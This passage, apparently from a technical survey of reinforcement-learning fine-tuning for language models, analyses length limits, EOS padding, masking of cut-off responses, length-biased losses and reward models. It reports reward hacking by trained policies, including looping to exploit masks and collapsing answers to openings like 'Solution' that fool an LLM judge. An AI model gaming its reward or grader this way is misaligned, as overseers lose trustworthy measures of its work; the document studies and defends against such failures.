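so P has to be greater than 0.5. The KL penalty can change this threshold a little. If the finished summary has a KL estimate 2 nats higher, then at a β of 0.05 it loses another 0.1 of reward, and P has to be greater than 0.6.

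A penalty must cover this gap for most prompts. Since a single question mark can change an unfinished summary's score by 2, a penalty of 0.6 would probably leave many cases where an unfinished summary still scores higher than a finished one. A very large penalty seems better for this reason, but it creates a different problem while the policy can't yet control the length of its summaries precisely.

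Suppose that when the policy attempts a full summary, it runs into the limit with probability q. It can avoid the risk by writing one short sentence, which always finishes and scores 0.3. The full attempt has an expected score of

(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × (1.4 − P)

and stopping early pays once this falls below 0.3.

| Chance of hitting the limit (q) | Penalty above which stopping early pays |
|---|---|
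| 2% | 30.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 2.5 |

With a penalty of 10 and a 10% chance of hitting the limit, the full attempt averages a reward of −0.05, so training favours the short sentence even though the full summary is better. If the policy became more skilled, it would hit the limit less often and could write full summaries again, but by then it may rarely attempt them.

PPO implementations usually rescale advantages, so a large penalty also makes differences in quality count for less, as the KL bonus could in the film-review task. If 5% of summaries are unfinished and score 10 points below the rest on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is 2.4. Rescaling then shrinks the difference between a good and a mediocre finished summary to about 40% of its former size.

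With a replacement score, finishing increases the reward whenever the finished summary scores above −1, regardless of the unfinished one's original score. The two rules can therefore give different results, as the table shows for three unfinished texts. The first score is from the invented example, and the others are from outputs that Huang and colleagues print.

| Reward model's output | Score replaced by −1 | Penalty of 1 subtracted |
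|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −1 | 0.4 |
| −1.83 | −1 | −2.83 |
| −6.7 | −1 | −7.7 |

Replacement is safer when an unfinished text gets a high score, because it ignores that score. It also treats all unfinished texts alike, so the policy can't learn from meaningless differences between them. Subtraction never raises an unfinished text's score above what the reward model gave it, but the result still depends on that unreliable score. A researcher could improve replacement by scoring the starting model's finished summaries before training and setting the fixed score below nearly all of theirs. A much lower score would add risk for little benefit, as in the example with short sentences.

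### Why EOS as padding produces a model that never stops

These penalties work well only if the policy sometimes ends a summary with EOS, which it learns to do in supervised training. But if EOS is also the padding token, the loss mask excludes the real EOS along with the padding, as the first section explained.

A model trained this way learns to produce the words of the summary but not when to stop. Its probability of producing EOS after the last word is roughly the same as it was after pretraining, and Huang and colleagues warn that such models often keep writing summary text without stopping.

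Reinforcement learning can't easily repair this. If the policy gives EOS a probability of one in 1,000 at every token, about 5% of its summaries finish within 53 tokens. In a batch of 512, the size used in the reproduction, that is about 26 finished summaries, enough for the reward to reinforce. At one in 100,000, about one summary finishes every four batches. Nearly every rollout then gets a score of −1, the value model learns to predict −1, and the penalty carries almost no information about how to avoid it.

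Huang and colleagues solve the problem with a separate padding token. Masking by position also works, because it can keep the first EOS and hide only the tokens after it, even if EOS and padding share a token ID. A researcher can catch the mistake before reinforcement learning starts by checking how many of the supervised model's summaries end before the length limit.

### The rule in current libraries

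PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models, torchtune, masks rollouts by position. The function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.sequence_processing* counts the stop tokens in each response from left to right. It keeps everything up to and including the first one, overwrites the rest with padding, and returns a mask that marks the overwritten positions. With 2 as the stop token and 0 as padding, the response 13, 2, 20 becomes 13, 2, 0, and the mask marks only the last position.

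If a response has no stop token, the function returns it unchanged and applies no penalty. The mask can't identify such a response either. If the stop token is 2, then 13, 30, 2 ends properly and 13, 30, 5 does not, but neither needs padding, so their masks are identical. To penalize unfinished responses, training code has to check for a stop token itself. It should check for every permitted stop token, since the function accepts a list and any token on it can end a response.

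Hugging Face's TRL library provides the subtraction rule as a setting called `missing_eos_penalty`, whose value must be positive. This setting and the separate one that specifies the stop token are both off by default. The documentation describes the penalty in two ways, as applying to responses that do not end with EOS and as applying when the model fails to generate EOS. These descriptions are equivalent if the code cuts each response at its first EOS. Otherwise, a response that contains EOS followed by more text fits only the first description.

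| Code | Required ending | If the ending is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | full stop in tokens 16–24, or line break in tokens 55–75 | score becomes −1 |
| Huang and colleagues | EOS within 53 tokens | score becomes −1 |
| TRL | EOS within the limit (53 tokens by default) | subtracts the chosen penalty, if any |
| torchtune's cutting function | any listed stop token | leaves the response unchanged |

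Hugging Face's benchmark for the TRL trainer uses the one-billion-parameter models from the 2024 reproduction, applies a penalty of 1, and cuts summaries at EOS. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. This shows that training works with the penalty, but the benchmark includes no run without it.

The effect of a penalty of 1 also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. In the trainer's sample log, two finished summaries score 3.9 and 6.8, and a deduction of 1 is modest compared with that 2.9-point difference. TRL also logs the number of EOS tokens generated. If the code cuts each response at the first EOS, each contains at most one, so a count well below the number of responses means that many are still hitting the length limit.

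## Reasoning answers that run into the length limit

A mathematics answer usually gives its result at the end, so if a length limit cuts it off, the checking program has nothing to check. A reward model can still score the words in a summary that was cut off. The unfinished mathematics answer might have been one line from the right result or stuck in a loop. Training code commonly scores it as wrong, leaves it out of the update, or deducts points gradually as responses approach the limit.

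The choice can affect a large part of each batch. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at the start of training. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that the share of cut-off responses exceeded 10% several times at a similar limit. Many of Skywork's cut-off responses were probably just long, since the starting model averaged about 12,500 tokens on competition problems with a limit of 32,000.

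### One group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem. Two are right, three are wrong and three are cut off at the length limit. A right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO then gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The code can also mask the cut-off responses by setting their advantage to zero, with or without counting them in the mean and standard deviation.

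| Treatment of cut-off responses | Right | Wrong | Cut off | Push towards finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Masked, but counted in the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Masked and not counted | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The last column treats finishing as a single yes-or-no choice in which the policy picks "yes" with probability 5/8. It gives the combined effect of all eight advantages on the logit of "yes". Each finished response contributes 3/8 of its advantage, and each cut-off response contributes −5/8 of its advantage. The column is only a rough approximation, because a real policy spreads this choice over thousands of tokens.

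In both masked rows, a response that doesn't finish gets a higher advantage than one that finishes with a wrong answer. The middle row still favours finishing overall, because the finished responses have an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the whole group. As long as cut-off responses earn zero, the finished ones can't average less than the group.

Suppose the policy makes a mistake partway through a response, after which every possible ending is wrong. If cut-off responses are masked, the policy gets −0.58 for finishing and 0 for writing until the limit, so training favours writing on. A policy that can tell when an attempt is hopeless could therefore learn to keep writing until it is cut off. Scoring cut-off responses as wrong favours neither choice, because both get −0.58.

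When the code also leaves cut-off responses out of the mean, nothing in the group favours finishing. The accuracy of the finished responses can then be misleading too. Here, two of the five finished responses are right, which is 40%. If two of the wrong ones had run over the limit, accuracy would be two out of three, or 67%, with no more problems solved.

### Masking in practice

Skywork compared all three treatments by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, with groups of 16 responses and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When Skywork masked cut-off responses and left them out of the mean, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses climbed steadily and accuracy over all responses fell. Skywork's report says that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". Masking cut-off responses but counting them in the mean gave results between those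 of the first treatment and no masking, the same order as in the table.

The reward over all responses fell, so this is a biased update rather than a decoder exploit. Anyone who logged only the finished responses would still have seen steady progress.

The report's own algebra separates the two ways to improve. For a given problem,

accuracy = P(finished) × accuracy of finished responses

In the main training run, which had no mask, the first 100 steps raised accuracy mostly by reducing the number of cut-off responses. Accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply and recovered only slowly. So scoring cut-off responses as wrong first taught the model to write shorter responses. After the first stage, the model's average length on the competition problems had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but its accuracy with a 32,000-token limit was comparable. In the comparison of masks,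 all three versions also reached the same accuracy with that limit, and Skywork's final recipe uses no mask.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found a more extreme version of the same failure in PPO, where the value model supplies the baseline that the group's mean supplies in GRPO. If training leaves cut-off responses out of the value model's update, the value model learns V, the average reward of finished responses. If training also leaves them out of the policy's update, the expected update is

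average over finished responses of [ (R − V) × gradient of log π(response) ]

Zhou and colleagues show that this is exactly the gradient of the average reward given that a response finishes. That average is the reward from finished responses divided by the probability of finishing. If a policy finishes twice as often and its finished responses succeed at the same rate, both quantities double, so the average doesn't change and the policy gets no credit for finishing more often. The proof assumes a perfect value model and treats a whole response as one action, so the result may not hold token by token.

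They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens. One run left cut-off responses out of both the policy's and the value model's updates. Its reward among finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. Another run kept cut-off responses in both updates, and its reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three runs left them out of the policy's update but kept them in the value model's (the middle row of the table), though it also had a burst of cut-off responses and a drop in reward near step 160.

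Together, the two sets of experiments are strong evidence against removing cut-off responses from the baseline. It is less clear whether to mask them in the policy's update, since Skywork did well without a mask but Zhou and colleagues' unmasked run was unstable.

### Soft punishment

In *DAPO*, an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for masking cut-off responses, because penalising them can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving these responses out of the loss, which they call overlong filtering, stabilised training and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

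Their second method, soft overlong punishment, warns the policy before it reaches the limit. It adds a length term to the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With L as the response's length in tokens, the term is

- 0, if L is at most L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache, if L is between that point and L_max
- −1, if L is greater than L_max

DAPO sets L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so deductions start after 16,384 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 after a half-point deduction. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit scores 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

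In the group of eight, a cut-off response now earns −2. Right answers get an advantage of +1.61, wrong ones −0.11 and cut-off ones −0.96. The push towards finishing rises from 1.73 to 2.89, but the penalty for being wrong almost disappears because the cut-off responses lower the group's mean nearly to the reward for a wrong answer. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the same deduction, wrong answers would get +0.16, so training would reinforce them for having ended. A developer who copies the formula should therefore scale the deduction to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

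Yu and colleagues report that soft punishment raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. They added it to a recipe that already included overlong filtering and a looser clipping range, so the three-point gain doesn't show what soft punishment does alone. If filtering stayed on, the deduction could directly affect only responses that finished within the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, not those that were cut off.

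He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested filtering and soft punishment separately in *VL Norm*, keeping the rest of the DAPO recipe. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with a 3,072-token limit on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Neither method was effective. Filtering produced the longest responses, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty. Soft punishment produced the shortest, which they believe limited exploration and performance.

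Their settings may have made soft punishment unusually harsh. The deductions covered an interval of 2,048 tokens. If that interval lay inside the limit, as it does in DAPO, a response began to lose reward after 1,024 tokens, so deductions applied to two thirds of the permitted length, compared with one fifth in DAPO.

### Short limits and long limits

Whether masking helps seems to depend partly on what the limit cuts off. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without overlong filtering as the limit rose in stages. Filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens training without it gave better results and shorter answers, particularly on programming. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern with eight-billion-parameter models. The benefit was substantial at 8,000 tokens and small at 20,000.

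*Part I* attributes this to differences in the cut-off responses. At 20,000 tokens, many of them repeated themselves or showed no sign of ending. At 8,000, more were coherent reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. Masking therefore avoids wrongly penalizing coherent reasoning at the shorter limit, but at the longer one it mostly exempts responses that should be penalized.

The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Masking gave no benefit in Skywork at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but it added six points in DAPO at a limit at least about twice as long. The starting model may matter as much as the limit, since DAPO's had no instruction tuning and Skywork's had already learned to write long solutions.

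Filtering also affected answer length differently at the two limits in *Part I*, making answers longer at 20,000 tokens but shorter at 8,000. The table above does not explain the shorter answers, because masking removes pressure to be brief.

### Masking only some of the responses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, treat the masked share as a setting that can take any value between none and all. Their models write programs, and their "conditional truncation mask" sets a response's advantage to zero only if it meets four conditions:

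- it has reached the maximum length
- the checker has not found it incorrect, so it is either right or incomplete
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them
- a random draw selects it, with a probability that the developer chooses

The code computes the group's mean and standard deviation before it applies the mask, as in the middle row of the table, so some push towards finishing should remain. Even so, answers lengthened faster and settled closer to the length limit when more responses were masked. Masking 30% of the eligible responses lengthened answers about as fast as masking every cut-off response. This fits the idea that a mask encourages the policy to keep writing when an attempt is going badly, but the curves would look the same if the policy were just learning to reason at greater length.

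Li and colleagues sampled eight responses to a problem and measured diversity as the fraction of all four-token sequences that were distinct. When the masked share was larger, this fraction fell faster and settled at a lower value.

Scores rose quickly, declined, and then levelled off. They reached the first peak sooner when a larger share was masked, but improved for longer and peaked higher when the share was smaller. Complete masking caused a rapid decline after the peak. The conditional mask avoided this decline and ended with higher scores than either complete masking or none. A developer who stopped at the first peak would see the early benefit of heavy masking but not the later decline.

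The full method also beat a version of DAPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.3%, compared with 20.4% for DAPO, and a four-billion-parameter model scored 37.7%, compared with 35.9%. When the limit was doubled at test time, the lead grew from 2.9 to 3.6 points for the smaller model and from 1.8 to 2.4 for the larger one. But the method also sets its sampling temperature according to the diversity of the model's output, so the mask may account for only part of the improvement.

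If the code follows the description literally, the repetition test misses some loops. It compares the last 128 tokens with the previous 128, which detects an exact loop only if the loop's length divides evenly into 128. The test catches a 32-token loop, but with a 50-token loop the second block starts 28 tokens further into the loop than the first, so the two blocks differ. A response stuck in that loop counts as non-repetitive, so it can be masked and avoid the penalty. Masking only a random fraction of non-repetitive responses limits the damage, because most such responses still get a negative advantage when the fraction is small.

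### Limits that leave a model too brief

A length limit can make a model stop too soon even without an explicit length penalty, because scoring cut-off responses as wrong already rewards brevity. Li and colleagues found that training with a small limit reduced both the length and the diversity of answers, and that the effect persisted after they raised the limit. The effect was stronger with tighter limits and longer training, and past a certain amount of training the models barely recovered.

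Skywork reports the opposite for mathematics. Its model learned to write much shorter answers in the first stage, but length and accuracy grew together in the later stages, when the length limit was higher. This may be because Skywork's starting model already wrote long solutions and could return to doing so when the limit rose. Li and colleagues mostly started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which may never have learned to write long solutions under a tight limit. Neither group tried the other's starting model on its own training schedule, so this explanation remains a guess.

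A developer can check for this problem by raising the length limit at test time and seeing whether accuracy improves. Training has probably taught the policy to stop too soon if its answers stay short and hard problems stay unsolved, while the starting model does better with the higher limit.

### Loops that fill the budget

Some responses exceed the length limit because they loop, and reinforcement learning is not always the cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B, described in the first section, was trained only to imitate another model's solutions, yet it often looped under greedy decoding. Whether a response ever ends can also depend on the decoder. If a model gives EOS a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 at every token, plain sampling will always end the response eventually, and at most 13% of responses will pass 20,480 tokens. The same model can generate forever under greedy decoding, or under top-k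 sampling if the filter excludes EOS throughout a loop.

A rise in looping during training is better evidence that reinforcement learning causes it. *Part I* reports that, as instruction-tuned models were trained, a growing proportion of their cut-off responses repeated themselves until the cutoff. It attributes this to the models becoming worse at predicting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. With overlong filtering, the proportion fell and stayed low.

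This result is only weak evidence against the suspicion that masks encourage stalling, because it measures loops as a proportion of cut-off responses. If 20 of 40 cut-off responses are loops, and filtering leads the policy to write 60 more responses that are cut off without looping, the proportion falls from 50% to 20% even though the number of loops is unchanged. Since filtering did lengthen answers at the 20,000-token limit, the number of loops per batch would be more informative.

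*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) describes a way to stop loops during generation. While training this 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, MiniMax found that complex prompts could lead to extremely long, repetitive responses, whose large gradients threatened to destabilise training. Searching for repeated strings missed loops that varied their wording. But token probabilities rose sharply once the model entered a loop, so MiniMax stopped generation whenever 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Under this rule, a loop that starts at token 5,000 ends at about token 8,000 instead of running to a 40,000-token limit. MiniMax says the rule prevented instability and sped up generation.

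The threshold of 0.99 is low enough to catch most exact loops that could last this long under plain sampling. To have an even chance of staying in a loop for 3,000 tokens, a model must give each token an average probability of about 0.9998. Ordinary text is unlikely to trigger the rule by accident. Even if each token independently had a 99.9% chance of passing the threshold, a given run of 3,000 tokens would have only a 5% chance of passing in full. Accidental triggers could become more likely if training raises the probabilities the policy assigns to everything it writes, or if a task requires copying a long file. The rule can also miss a loop that restates an idea in different words, because a single token below the threshold resets the count.

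Whether early stopping gives the policy something new to exploit depends on how the code scores the halted response. MiniMax's description of the rule omits both the scoring and the number of responses halted. If a halted response counts as wrong, the policy benefits from evading the rule only if it goes on to find the right answer, which is what a developer would want. If the code masks the response, a loop gets an advantage of zero and does better than a wrong answer, just as running over the limit does. The policy could also get that zero after 3,000 high-probability tokens, without reaching the length limit.

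DAPO's soft length penalty, which MiniMax says it used, could create an incentive to loop early even when the code scores loops as wrong. If the penalty depends only on the number of tokens, a looping response halted at token 8,000 earns −1 on DAPO's scale, while one that keeps reasoning until the limit earns −2. A response that is going to fail would then score higher by looping early. Giving halted responses the full length deduction removes this advantage. MiniMax reports no such behaviour, but a developer could check for it by logging the share of responses halted for looping separately from the share that reach the limit.

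MiniMax also used early stopping to address a different failure. As it raised the length limit in steps from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of responses became garbled. Wrong responses lengthened faster than right ones and reached the limit first, so tokens late in a response received mostly negative advantages. Negative advantages push probability onto other tokens without indicating which are better, so enough of them at positions that few right answers reach can plausibly garble the text there. MiniMax combined early stopping with tighter clipping and a change in how the loss weights long responses, but it doesn't report the effect of each change alone.

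## Rewards and losses that favour longer or shorter answers

Answers can get longer or shorter during training even when few of them reach the length limit. The scorer may give higher scores to answers of a certain length, so the policy earns more reward by moving towards that length. Or the loss may give each token in a long answer less weight than each token in a short one, even if length has no effect on the score. Average length plotted against training steps can look the same in both cases. A researcher can tell them apart by scoring a fixed set of answers of different lengths, without any training, because a length bias in the scorer will show up in those scores and a bias in the loss, which affects only the updates, will not.

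### How much of a reward gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training came from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three tasks, each with its own reward model. The tasks were WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

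They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward within each bucket. In an invented example, answers of 100 to 120 tokens have an average reward of 0.30 before training and 0.35 after it, so that bucket's gain is 0.05, however many answers moved to longer buckets. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the part of the improvement that length doesn't explain.

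They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates in the table measure how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Task | Tokens per answer, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
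|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 / 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 / 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so few length buckets held both. A KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. The starting model for Stack already wrote close to the length limit, which probably left more of the gain to come from features other than length.

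The formula's win rates don't mean that the annotators simply picked the longer text. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Answers trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, they averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target by being more descriptive. But repetition isn't always improbable under a reference model, since Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely.

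The preference for length came from the reward models, which exaggerated a mild tendency in their training data. In WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer one. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

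Singhal and colleagues tried to keep PPO from lengthening answers by strengthening the KL penalty, deducting reward for length, rescaling rewards, and leaving long answers out of the update. In some runs, the model failed to learn at all. In the others, answers still grew longer than the starting model's and earned less reward than under ordinary PPO.

Balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length worked on one task out of three. On Stack, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and annotators preferred them to the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

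The reward model gives long answers high scores even when it receives exactly the text the policy generated. This bias is therefore a fault in the reward model rather than a decoder exploit, and a perfect generation function would not remove it.

### Dividing the loss by length

A length bias can also arise when the scorer checks only whether the answer is right. GRPO, as mentioned earlier, divides each response's loss by its length. Leaving out clipping and any KL term, the update moves the weights in the direction

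average over responses of [ (A / length) × gradient of log π(response) ]

where A is the response's advantage and log π(response) is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient has no division by length. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, GRPO spreads a fixed advantage over more tokens as the response gets longer. It therefore penalises a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens one tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100.

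GRPO's division by response length acts as a hidden reward that depends on length. If a score depends only on the response, the average of the score times the gradient of log π(response) is the gradient of the average score. With the baseline held fixed, GRPO therefore trains as if each response's reward were its advantage A divided by its length.

In an invented group of four answers, two are right and two are wrong, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The last column shows Dr. GRPO, the corrected loss that Liu and colleagues propose. It divides by a constant, here 1,000 tokens, and leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

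| Answer | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

The corrected weights no longer depend on length. They are also smaller overall, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. Under GRPO, a policy that has already made a fatal mistake loses 0.010 on the hidden scale if it stops at 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it continues to 1,000. A policy that is heading towards a correct answer gains more if it keeps the answer short.

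This doesn't necessarily make every answer longer. In the table, right and wrong answers of the same length have opposite weights. These cancel if the policy is equally accurate at both lengths and the text generated so far doesn't predict whether the answer will be right. The bias has an effect only if something in the text, such as a contradiction or a failed check, lets the policy treat failures differently from successes.

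Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition-style mathematics with GRPO and with the corrected loss. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the corrected loss made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the GRPO loss may also have caused some of the steady growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Researchers often took that growth as a sign of developing reasoning.

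Dr. GRPO changes two things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO does not, and this gives extra weight to problems that nearly all or nearly none of the responses solve. In a group of eight with one right answer, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 when four are right, so GRPO gives the harder problem about 1.5 times the weight. If hard problems tend to get long answers, removing that extra weight could affect length too.

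Liu and colleagues' full recipe raised a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the test's 30 problems. This is the paper's best-known score, but it is weaker evidence for the new loss because the gain reflects reinforcement learning as a whole, including the choice of model, prompt format and training questions.

The fault predates GRPO. PPO's published formula sums over tokens, but Liu and colleagues found that the PPO code in all five open projects they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so taking the mean only divides by a constant.

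Correcting the bias can make updates noisier. If every token added independent noise of the same size, a 1,000-token answer would contribute ten times as much variance as a 100-token one under the corrected loss, but only a tenth as much under GRPO. The corrected loss also applies the full negative advantage to every token of a long failed answer. MiniMax blamed garbled text on late tokens having mostly negative advantages, so very long responses may need other safeguards.

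By the definition at the start, this is a biased update, not a decoder exploit. A wrong answer earns zero reward at any length, and replacing the generation function with plain sampling would not remove the division from the loss.

### A reward for staying within a range

A scorer that deliberately rewards a certain length can work against a loss that has its own length bias. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) uses both to train three-billion-parameter models to answer questions about charts. Its length reward is 1 if the response length falls between two thresholds and 0 otherwise. Sinha and colleagues reason that longer working usually helps, but that very long working leads models to overthink and hallucinate. Their loss has a length bias because it divides by response length.

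Singhal and colleagues' formula rewards every step towards the target length, but a reward for falling within a range gives no credit for getting closer to it. If all the responses in a group are too long, they all get zero for length, and that term provides no training signal. A right answer gets 1 for accuracy, and any response of acceptable length gets 1 for length. A right answer that is one token too long therefore ties with a wrong answer that fits, unless another part of the reward separates them. Chart-RVR also rewards the format, the chart type, the reconstructed data table and the reasoning steps.

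The length reward is the same for all responses between the lower and upper thresholds, but the loss still favours some lengths because it divides by the number of tokens in each response. If the thresholds were 200 and 600 tokens, for example, a response with a given negative advantage would get three times the penalty per token at 200 tokens as at 600. Poor responses would tend to drift towards the upper threshold and good ones towards the lower. Dividing by a constant instead would remove this drift.

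The policy could also pad a thin explanation to reach the lower threshold. Repairing the sampler wouldn't help, because the reward would count the padding even if the generation function were perfect. A developer could instead check whether accuracy depends on the added text.

### Judges that accept an opening line

Training can also shrink responses to almost nothing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy on reasoning questions with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes (reward 1) or no (reward 0). In one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

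Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges ten such responses, such as a single space or a colon, on five sets of questions. None of the ten contains an answer, so every "yes" is an error. The table shows the average error rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
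| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Same 7B model, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same 7B model, with 20,000 opening sentences added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The incentive to collapse is large. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted "Solution" as an answer 90.5% of the time. A policy that solved 60% of such problems would receive an average reward of 0.60 if the judge graded every answer accurately, but it could receive about 0.90 by writing only "Solution" each time.

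A loss that divides by response length would speed up the collapse. If a response consists of two tokens, "Solution" and EOS, each gets 150 times the weight of a token in a correct 300-token answer with the same advantage. The corrected loss removes this extra weight, but the two-token response still receives the false reward.

As with the caption fragments, a KL penalty could counteract the false reward if β is large enough. If the reference model stops after "Solution" once in a million times, a policy that nearly always stops there loses 0.69 to the penalty when β is 0.05, which is more than the 0.30 it gains in the example. When β is 0.001, it loses only about 0.01.

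To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. In the last three rows of the table, which use the same base model, ordinary training as a grader removed most of the errors, and the added examples removed most of the rest. The judge trained with the added examples agreed with human graders about as well as the one trained without them.

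Those low rates cover ten fixed responses, none of which appeared in the added training data, but a policy in training can try many more. Zhao and colleagues found further examples by searching for phrases with similar meanings, including "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as correct on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

Other defences were less consistent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the larger judge's prompt, so that it only compared the response with the reference answer, cut its error rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. A judge may also need the question to assess answers to open-ended questions.

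Fixing the generation function would not help, because the judge receives the whole response and still accepts it. Forbidding EOS for the first 100 tokens would hide the collapse, but the policy could still output "Solution" followed by filler. If the recipe has a KL penalty, this minimum length could also bring back the bonus for forbidden tokens that von Werra found in TRL.

### Repetition and stray tokens in stories

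Creative writing has no reference answer, so judges often use a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot and believable characters. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and compared two ways of using a rubric. In the fixed version, called Rubrics as Rewards, the judge scores each story between 0 and 1 against the whole rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but comparisons with the starting model's stories showed no consistent improvement during training.

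In their own method, the judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven stories in its group that it beats. They chose 100 steps because, in training on a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

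| Model | Repetition score | Final entropy relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria added gradually | 7.52 | 0.93 |

The repetition score measures how often stories reuse the same word sequences. Some stories generated after training on the fixed rubric also contained stray non-English tokens, and one broke off mid-sentence. Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the lower repetition did not come with lower quality.

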